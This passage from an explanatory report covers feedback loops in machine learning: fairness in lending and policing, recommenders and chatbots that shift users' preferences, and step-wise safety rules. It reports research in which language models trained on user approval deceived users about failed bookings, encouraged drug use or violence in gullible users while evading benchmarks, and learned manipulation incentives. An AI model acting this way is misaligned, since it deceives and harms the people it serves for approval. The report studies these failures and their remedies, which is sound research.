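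$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

where R_k is the group's average error, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of error, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

Their simplest example has two equally large groups. The model outputs one number, θ, while the right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other. With squared error, the best θ is 0, which gives both groups an error of 1. Suppose that by chance 51% of users belong to the +1 group. The best θ moves to 0.02, so the larger group's error falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04. If a fraction e^(−error) of each group stays each round, and new users join at the rate that would keep two equal groups at a constant size, the larger group's share grows from 51% to 51.1%, and the imbalance keeps growing. The only other fixed points have θ at −1 or +1, which gives one group an error of 0 and the other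 an error of 4.

Whether a fair starting point is stable depends on how much a small change in the mix of users shifts errors from one group to another, and how strongly the user numbers resist such a change. In this example the first quantity is 4 and the second is about 3.4, so the fair point is unstable because the first is larger. A simulation of a two-group classification task showed the same pattern. The groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy, but after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from one of them.

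This loop meets all four conditions from the start of the report, at least inside the model. Each retraining achieves the lowest average error available, the user base changes, that change alters the next round of training, and one group ends up worse off than under another training method that Hashimoto and colleagues tested. That method, *distributionally robust optimisation*, minimises the worst average error over all user mixes reasonably close to the current one. In practice it ignores examples with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones. It requires a lower bound on the size of the smallest group but no information about who belongs to it. In the simulation it kept accuracy at about 80%.

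The researchers also tested text autocomplete systems trained on different mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They collected feedback from 1,000 crowd workers, who each retyped tweets in one of the two dialects. Among those who typed the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The researchers did not follow these people over time, but used their answers in the equation above to infer how the user base would change. They consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

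### Police records that follow the patrols

In the next model, from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the state is a crime log, and one officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area, represents the log. The colour of a ball drawn from the urn decides where the officer goes, and the ball then goes back in. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in too. The officer discovers crime at the true local rate and doesn't invent or exaggerate anything, so every record can be true.

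If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, and the odds of each split depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The officer never learns from the log that the areas have the same crime rate, because the officer collects more data wherever the log already shows more crime.

If the crime rates in two areas are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the second area, though it would get 52.4% of them if patrols were proportional to crime. In the urn model, an area's share of the balls is its chance of being patrolled, and crime found there adds balls of its colour. Suppose 90% of the balls are already the second area's colour. New balls arrive at relative rates of 0.9 × 11% for that area and 0.1 × 10% for the other, so the second area gets 90.8% of the new balls and its share rises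 further. In a simulation of the urn using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, every patrol went to the area with more crime, which would have received 56.7% under a proportional split.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the log no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports can't remove all of the distortion, but their formula implies that they can remove most of it. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, giving reports and discoveries equal weight lowers the second area's share from 100% to 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes that people report crime at the true rate everywhere and that patrols don't affect how much they report, which the researchers doubt.

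They also offer a correction that doesn't change the prediction software. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there before updating the log, and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In the urn model, this leads to the correct split. The researchers also tried it in a year-long simulation of PredPol, a commercial system. PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the true ratio with the correction, but varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at that ratio without it.

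The harm in this model is a misallocation of patrols. The model doesn't measure how extra policing affects residents, or how too little affects the other area. It also depends on police data tracking true crime rates, and the correction may fail if the data don't.

### A temporary rule with a lasting effect

Feedback can also help a disadvantaged group. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models two groups of workers with the same distribution of ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work. A better reputation makes education easier to get for the group's next generation, for instance through better access to resources.

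Suppose employers set one education threshold for everybody. They treat applicants with equal education equally, so their hiring passes a common fairness test. But workers in the group with the worse reputation pay more to reach the threshold, so fewer of them do, the group's reputation stays poor, and the inequality can last indefinitely.

Hu and Chen's remedy applies only to entry-level jobs, where employers must hire from each group in proportion to its share of the population. Workers then move to a permanent market where employers can hire whomever they like. The rule gives more workers from the disadvantaged group a chance to do well, their success improves the group's reputation, and education becomes cheaper for those who follow. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to a single stable state in which they do equally well. By then employers would hire proportionally anyway, so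 the rule stops having an effect. If employers have unmet demand for skilled workers, one group does better than it would without the rule and the other does no worse.

This is the same equal-selection rule that lowered scores in the lending example. The extra people selected there were likely to default, and defaulting left them worse off. The labour model assumes that the groups are equally able, and in it each person's success makes success easier for others. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) likewise proves that one fairness rule can have opposite long-run effects depending on how decisions change people's qualifications. A regulator choosing between these rules would need evidence about what happens to the people whose selection depends on that choice.

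A more recent paper, *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), gives reason to doubt that such a rule can safely end. In its model, two equal groups reach parity on average over the long run, but chance alone repeatedly creates temporary gaps between them. If network effects give one group even a very small advantage, a gap can persist. Reaching equality once would therefore not be a good reason to stop checking for gaps.

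### Lending over many rounds

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a simulation tool that Google researchers used to extend the lending model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds. They found that a bank can equalise true positive rates in every round without equalising them overall. Suppose that in the first year groups A and B each have 100 applicants who would repay, and half of them get loans in each group. In the second year A has 20 such applicants and B has 200, and 80% of them get loans in each group. The rates are equal in each year, but over both years 55% of the applicants who would repay get loans in A and 70% in B. The bank would pass a yearly audit but fail one covering both years.

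People may also stop applying after repeated rejections. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a lending simulator in which a group's approvals affect how often its members apply. A lender trained to equalise true positive rates between men and women met that goal early. The constraint then had no further effect, and the lender behaved much like one trained only to maximise profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the researchers instead penalised the gap in average wealth, nearly everyone received loans and the gap closed, while the lender still made about two thirds of the maximum profit.

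These results favour generous lending partly because of how the simulator is designed. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier, but a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. The simulator therefore leaves out the harm that defaults did to borrowers in Liu and colleagues' model.

A fairer policy can also become better for the lender once the population has responded. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) starts with a set of policies that each make the best available trade-off between the lender's losses and fairness on today's data, then evaluates each policy on the population it would create. In the earlier example, the bank breaks even on borrowers at the score where 80% repay. A loan to one of them raises their score by 30 points on average, so the bank may face a better applicant next time.

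Valdrighi and colleagues' theorem states this precisely for fairness defined as reducing the burden on the worse-off group. Suppose disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point end up less costly to the lender if accepted than if rejected. Then for any policy that puts too little weight on fairness, some fairer available policy is better for the lender, for fairness or for both, and worse for neither. If fairness instead means closing the gap between the groups, the lender may reject more of the advantaged group, so the result holds only if its gains on the disadvantaged group outweigh the resulting losses.

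Valdrighi and colleagues warn against treating a lower loss for the lender as evidence of better outcomes for applicants. If the lender measures its loss by prediction errors, that loss can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy and their defaults easier to predict. The biased-coin bank in the previous section reduced its error in a similar way.

### Constraining the delayed impact directly

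Since a fairness rule can fail to protect its intended outcome, an alternative is to set a rule for the outcome itself. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. The best policy then lends up to the peak of the outcome curve, or as close to it as the limit allows, which requires the bank to know the curve.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses records of past decisions instead of that knowledge. Its algorithm, ELF, needs data on what happened to people after an earlier model's predictions, such as their savings rate two years after a loan decision. Users choose the minimum acceptable average outcome for a group and the probability of error they will tolerate, such as 5%.

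ELF trains a candidate model on part of the data, then estimates the candidate's delayed impact by reweighting past outcomes in the rest. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant with probability 0.5 and the candidate would approve them with probability 0.8, each approved applicant's outcome gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. ELF then calculates a confidence bound on the average outcome. It returns the candidate only if the bound meets the user's minimum, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". Weber and colleagues prove that the probability of ELF returning a model that violates the minimum is no higher than the user tolerates. With enough data, ELF will also find an acceptable model if one exists.

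The guarantee requires the old model to have made its decisions partly at random, with known probabilities. A bank that always rejected people below a fixed score has no data on how loans would have affected them, so ELF can't evaluate a model that would lend to them. The effects of a decision must also stay the same over time, which is a strong assumption when outcomes take years to appear. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that data from a decade ago may not describe the present. ELF also treats people as independent of one another, so its guarantee doesn't cover loops in which one group's departure or reputation changes later decisions about others.

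Research on long-term fairness has grown, but *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, finds that most fairness methods still assess fairness at a single point in time. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses cases where lenders see repayment outcomes only for the applicants they approve. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) finds that fairness in the immediate benefits of decisions needn't conflict with long-term fairness.

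The main obstacle is still finding out how decisions affect people. *FairSense* (2025) simulates lending, policing and opioid-risk scoring under many settings to identify which matter most for long-term fairness, but its results are only as reliable as its models of the world. The alternative is to vary real decisions, which could mean deciding bail by coin flip, in an example from Valdrighi and colleagues.

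## Systems rewarded by people whose preferences they change

Recommenders and chatbots often learn from clicks, watch time or thumbs-up ratings, and a system that changes what people want also changes what they will approve of. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants or approves of that the system helped to cause. It can raise the system's score even if the person would have objected to the change beforehand. A rule about approval may therefore change in meaning as people change, unlike a rule about loan defaults, because a default means the same thing whichever model the bank uses and however its borrowers have changed.

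Developers often treat feedback as a fixed standard. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender used by the short-video app Kuaishou. The report favours training on users' reactions over training on a model of those reactions because, it says, the reactions "directly reflect real user preferences". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out a similar assumption in personalised assistants that take a user's current inferred preferences as their target.

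### A reward function that moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action *a* in a situation *s* and receives a reward. They then add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change both:

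$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\qquad R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The left-hand expression gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state. The right-hand expression is the reward, which now depends on θ, so a person can judge the same action good in one cognitive state and bad in another.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's ratings depend on which state he is in:

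| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, with each step rated at the time. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Pushing conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 against 0), but pushing is better over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). For any horizon longer than two steps, pushing at every step is the best policy.

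A rule that Bob must approve of every item would block the first push. Without that rule, the system makes the push despite his objection because it maximises total approval, and his later approval outweighs the objection. But the rule would not stop a system that could change Bob's preferences gradually, through items he approved of one at a time.

Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob's eventual satisfaction doesn't show that 800 is better than 100, because the comparison adds up ratings from two versions of Bob as though both used the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption.

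Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to convert him, because each push now scores −100. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, each push scores +100 indefinitely. If he later lost interest on his own, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him back, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could keep encouraging the unhealthy thinking the client arrived with.

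A system that maximises people's initial preferences can also push them into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system gets him to become a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which fails in at least one of their small examples.

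| Notion | What the system aims for | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High ratings from the person at each moment | Makes it worthwhile to convert Bob |
| Final reward | High ratings of every step from the person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | High ratings of every step from the person at the start | Locks preferences in and pushes Derek into poetry |
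| Natural-shifts reward | High ratings from the person as they would have become without the system | Still pushes Derek, and gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | High real-time ratings, without altering how preferences would have developed | Forbids welcome influence, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | A high rating for the next step only | Permits clickbait and prevents useful planning |
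| Privileged reward | High ratings from one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still move the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | A result that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction when the versions disagree |

Among the policies that pass its test, ParetoUD picks one for which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. For Bob, it picks inaction because his natural self rates every push as worse than doing nothing.

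Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained on human comparisons of their answers, which is closer to final reward because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them. The examples prove that each notion can fail, but they can't show how often deployed systems fail in these ways.

### Planning less far ahead

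Converting Bob increases total reward only over three or more steps, so an obvious remedy is to make the system plan over fewer. Suppose a push earns *C* less reward than doing nothing at first, then *g* more on each later step. Over *H* steps, the push increases total reward when *g*(*H* − 1) > *C*. For Bob, *C* is 110 and *g* is 90. Carroll and colleagues prove a broader result for changes that can't be undone. If the person's average long-run rating would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a long enough planning horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system. A short horizon removes that incentive, but it also rules out plans that take more steps than the system considers.

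A system that considers only its next reward can still change people's preferences if the action that changes them is rewarded immediately. Suppose a reader rates an ordinary article 10 and a clickbait article 12, but each clickbait article lowers the ratings of all later articles by 1 because the reader trusts the service less. A system that considers only the next article always chooses clickbait, which rates 2 points higher than an ordinary article would. Its ratings over ten articles total 75, while ordinary articles would have totaled 100. A system that planned for all ten could get the highest total by using clickbait only for the last two.

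This example meets all four conditions for harm through a loop. Every choice follows the rule "show the article the reader would rate higher", the reader's trust falls, lower trust makes later articles less welcome, and the total is worse than with ordinary articles. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. No single horizon is therefore safe in every case, and setting a short one doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

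### When the training method brings back the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners that should optimize only for the present do so. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent trained only on its current reward should never cooperate, so if it does, training has taught it to increase its later rewards by changing later conditions.

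Ordinary training almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often failed, even though each learner's training still counted only the current reward. Learners that had cooperated earlier were in better conditions when they were scored, so the selection step tended to copy them. Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs without population-based training, and cooperated about 80–90% of the time in those runs.

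They also built a toy news recommender in which users grow more interested in any topic it shows them. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation had preference shift built in, but the training method increased it. Performance was measured the same way with and without population-based training, so an audit of the measure alone would have missed this effect. The experiment tracked how users' interests changed and how that change affected later performance, but it didn't measure whether the users were worse off.

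Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by *context swapping*, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This worked in the simple tests, apart from some cooperation in small populations. It did not work in the recommender.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

Four years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

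Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. Simulated users couldn't see when a booking had failed, and the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving the other users appropriate advice. It still did so when the backgrounds didn't reveal that the gameable users were gullible.

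Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks missed this behaviour. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the model's scores were no different from the original model's. Benchmark questions don't contain the personal cues that trigger the behaviour, so adding more questions of the same kind would not reveal it.

Training on data that was up to 75% safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A rule against false statements would allow that question.

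Most of the other behaviour Williams and colleagues found would break an ordinary rule in a single reply. Much of it also exploits weaknesses the simulated users already had, without changing their preferences. The advice task comes closer to the moving-reward model, because the chatbot's advice leads the user to act in a way that affects their later ratings. But the researchers programmed harmful choices to feel good in the short term, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no clear increase in harm compared with one or two steps, possibly because the training was unstable. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but weak evidence about gradual preference shift.

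### Approval from real users

Researchers at Meta have since trained a chatbot on approval from real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, up from about 0.10% of replies to 0.128%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

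When a chatbot was rewarded for getting hearts from users, its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations, sometimes when the user showed no sign of wanting to leave. No rule forbids saying goodbye, but Han and colleagues show that approval from real users can reward behaviour that nobody intended. They didn't measure whether the users' preferences changed.

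Sincere politeness can mislead a system that learns from users and start a feedback loop, even if what the users want never changes. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small shopping agent learned from simulated users, some of whom thanked it warmly and left after it had failed. In three of five runs, it mistook one to three of these goodbyes for success on the first night. In those runs, its score collapsed and never recovered, and at least 96% of what it learned came from failed attempts.

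Replacing momentary approval with a longer-term measure doesn't solve the problem. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They wanted more users to come back on later days. In simulations, selecting replies directly for predicted return visits had little effect. Selecting only for users' agreement with the chatbot achieved 95% of the predicted gain from a combination of 26 signals, but users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in expressed distress to users disclosing less, not feeling better.

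The company deployed a version trained on the combined signals, which also rewarded signs of insight and penalised complaints. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users per version, the share of users returning after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Positive emotion, insight and agreement with the chatbot also increased. The test didn't measure symptoms of depression. Earlier data from Ash link heavier use to greater improvement, but more return visits could also be a sign of dependence.

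### Removing the incentive to change people

Another approach is to penalise preference shift directly. Carroll and colleagues cite simulations from 2022 in which a recommender learned from users' histories how their preferences change, which makes it possible to estimate how they would have developed naturally. In Bob's case, suppose the system loses λ points for each step that leaves him a conspiracy theorist. Converting him then pays when

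$$(90-\lambda)H>200$$

With a penalty of 50, the system has an incentive to change people's preferences over horizons of six steps or more. With a penalty of 80, it has that incentive over 21 steps or more, and only a penalty of at least 90 removes the incentive at every horizon. A penalty that looks effective in a short test could therefore fail in a longer deployment.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the benefit of changing the person instead of adding a cost. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. A user's preferences are an example. Write *U* for the total reward, Z_a for how the preferences develop after action *a*, and Z_ā for how they would develop after a default action ā. The system then maximises

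$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\,]\quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a,\,Z_a)\,]$$

The calculation includes all of the action's effects except those that come from changing the user's preferences. If the default is to do nothing, every push scores −100, because the calculation uses the ratings Bob would give if nobody had converted him.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach an ice cream by a long path worth 1 point or a short path worth 10. A person is blocking the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into a river to take it. The path-specific agent values the short path as though the person would still be in the way after a push, so it takes the long one. If the person has fallen in by accident, it takes the short path. It has no incentive to move the person, but also none to help them.

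When the researchers applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' toy recommender, preferences drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. They drifted even under random recommendations, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if their preferences can withstand influence that isn't aimed at changing them, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. The method also needs an estimate of what would have happened after the default action. For more than one step, experiments alone can't provide that estimate, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

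### Education and therapy also change preferences

A good teacher or therapist often changes what people want, so a system that never did so would be useless for some purposes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she welcomes the nudges and would want them even when she is tired.

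Diana's ratings are exactly the same as Bob's, but the system influences her with nudges instead of conspiracy theories. Any formula that uses only the ratings and how they change must give the same result in both cases. A penalty large enough to protect Bob also stops the system from nudging Diana off the couch, and so does ParetoUD. Many people would want the system to influence Diana but not Bob, but the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the model. Even then, nudging Diana could be paternalistic, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest.

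*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers the same problem for moral judgments, which can also change over time. It suggests that an AI system should follow changes that come from careful deliberation and may need to ignore others. Telling them apart requires knowing why a person's view changed, which ratings don't show. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that a system's success at satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people's agency or gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

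Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can rate a change in their own preferences as well as the actions that follow from it. Diana could then sign up for nudges in advance, and Bob could refuse conspiracy theories. But their answers might still depend on whether the developer asked them before or after their preferences changed.

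## When a rule on single steps does keep the outcome safe

A rule on single steps can keep a whole trajectory safe if it checks each step against a limit on where the trajectory may go. Asking people whether they approve of each step doesn't do this, and it can fail even when their preferences never change.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) imagines a person wearing a device that passes an electric current through the body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same. Each week the person can try out different settings, then must either stay at the current one or move up by one for $10,000. They can never move back down. Each move up seems to bring $10,000 and no extra pain. At setting 1,000 the person has $10 million and is in so much pain that they would return it all to have the device turned off.

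Unlike Bob in the previous section, the self-torturer wants the same things throughout. They prefer taking each step to staying where they are, but they end up in a state they consider worse than the one they started in.

### A limit fixed in advance

In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) traces the mistake to a moving baseline. The person compares each setting only with the one just below it, but should compare it with all the earlier settings, including zero. The evaluator in the spreadsheet example at the start of the report also used a moving baseline.

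The usual reply to the puzzle is that the person should decide at the start where to stop, and then stop there. Quinn held that a reasonable plan still binds the person if they correctly anticipated the facts when making it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the philosopher Michael Bratman adds that someone who abandons the plan can expect to regret it. White objects that this doesn't explain what goes wrong for a person who never made a plan. On White's view, a person may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not they made one.

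White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson for finding the limit. The person should stop at the highest setting that they prefer to every lower one. If neighbouring settings are too close to judge, the person can compare settings 50 apart. Someone who prefers 300 to all the lower settings in that series, but finds 350 worse than one of them, should stop at 300.

Philosophers disagree about whether any single step is a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), argue that none has to be, because living without much pain is a vague goal that no single step defeats. The person only has to stop at some point before the pain becomes too great. If they are right, a reviewer with perfect judgment could inspect every step and find no bad one.

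Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy reply that neighbouring settings must differ. Over many trials, the person might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. Expected pain therefore rises with each step, and eventually the rise isn't worth the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that this argument can't help when every step carries the same small, independent risk, as smoking would if each cigarette had the same chance of causing a cancerous mutation. The trade-off would then be the same at every step, so there would be no tipping point. A limit on the total number of cigarettes would still work.

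### Staying inside a safe region

Control engineers have a precise way to turn such a limit into a rule for each step. They call a region *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves, and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as this property. Write *s* for the state, *a* for an action, *w* for outside influences and *f* for the function that gives the next state. The rule allows an action only if

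$$f(s,a,w)\in S\quad\text{for every possible } w$$

where S is the safe region. S must also contain no dead ends, so every state in it needs at least one allowed action. If the system starts in S, the first allowed action leaves it in S, where another allowed action exists, and so on indefinitely.

The condition about dead ends is easy to overlook. A car ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it may already be going too fast to stop. A rule against touching the wall is therefore too weak, but a rule that the car must always be able to stop in time is strong enough.

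Suppose the person in the spreadsheet example, whose unaided success rate starts at 80% and falls by 2% of its current value with each full answer, sets a floor of 70%. The assistant can also leave a task to them without reducing their skill. The rule allows six full answers, which lower the success rate to 70.9%, and blocks the seventh, which would lower it to 69.5%. If each practice task raised the rate by 1% of its value, the assistant could then continue giving about one full answer for every two practice tasks.

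For systems that change continuously, engineers use a *control barrier function*, *h*, which measures the distance to the edge of the region. Here it would be the success rate minus 70 points. The rule allows an action if

$$\dot h(s,a)\ \geq\ -\alpha\big(h(s)\big)$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but at the edge it may not shrink at all. According to a theorem that *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) reviews, if every state in the region has an action that meets this condition, any controller that always picks such actions, and varies them smoothly enough, keeps the system inside.

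*Shielding* applies the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a separate program, the shield, prevents the learner from taking actions that would violate a safety specification. The shield can be designed without knowing how the learner works, and in the paper's experiments the shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) treats the calculation of which states are safe as a game against the environment. A state is safe if some strategy keeps all later states safe whatever the environment does.

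The rule must be stricter to allow for errors in that model. If an answer might remove up to 3% of the person's skill instead of 2%, only four answers are certain to respect the floor. If the loss is 2% but the skills test is accurate only to within three points, the starting rate of 80% could really be 77%, and only four answers are safe. With both problems, only three are safe. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains that ignoring outside disturbances weakens the guarantee, since the system may then stay only within a somewhat larger region than intended.

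### Spending from a budget

A budget can work without measuring the state if there is a known limit on how much of the budget each step can use and a known rule for adding up those amounts. The best-developed example is *differential privacy*, which limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer that receives regular counts of how many employees are getting prenatal care. No single count identifies anyone, but if the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, the counts before and after can together reveal that the new employee is pregnant.

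Adding random noise to each count protects the employee. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. For any two databases D and D′ that differ only in whether they include one person, and any set of results E, the noisy procedure M must satisfy

$$P(M(D)\in E)\ \leq\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in E)+\delta$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.105, which is strong protection for one query. If an analyst makes 100 such queries, the simple rule is to add their ε values. The total is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and so gives hardly any protection.

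Simple addition covers the worst case, which is extremely rare. In Steinke's example, the noise has to fall on the unlucky side every time, and for 100 queries the probability of this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. An advanced theorem allows a small extra failure probability, or slack, written δ̃. For *k* queries with δ = 0, the total is then at most

$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\tilde\delta)}$$

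With 100 queries at 0.1 and a slack of 0.00001, this comes to about 5.9, or a factor of roughly 350. Kairouz and colleagues then found the exact limit for repeated queries of this kind, and *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes later refinements.

A rule that limits each query's privacy loss to 0.1 guarantees little by itself, because losses accumulate over many queries. The rule also has to refuse any query that would push the total over a set budget. If the budget is 1, each query uses the full 0.1, and the losses are simply added, the rule would refuse the eleventh query. Feedback from answers to later queries doesn't break this protection, which holds even if an attacker already knows a lot about the person and chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

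A privacy budget that renews every day doesn't limit the total privacy loss. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) examined how Apple's software collected data such as new words and emojis. Each item added 1 or 2 to the privacy loss, and the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day. Because this allowance reset daily, the loss could reach 480 after 30 days and had no upper limit.

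The skill floor also works as a budget if losses are measured in logarithms. Each answer uses −ln 0.98, or 0.0202, and the total available for a fall from 80% to 70% is ln(80/70), or 0.1335. That is enough for 6.6 answers, so the limit is again six. But this calculation assumes that every answer reduces skill by the same proportion. If earlier answers make later ones more harmful, each answer has to be counted at the largest loss it could cause, whatever came before it, and nobody has a theorem that gives this number for a chatbot's effect on a person.

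### Limiting the expected total

A third kind of rule limits the average. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a standard planning model in which the next state depends, partly by chance, on the current state and action. The planner looks for the policy π that earns the most reward *r* while keeping the expected total cost *c* within a limit *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\leq d$$

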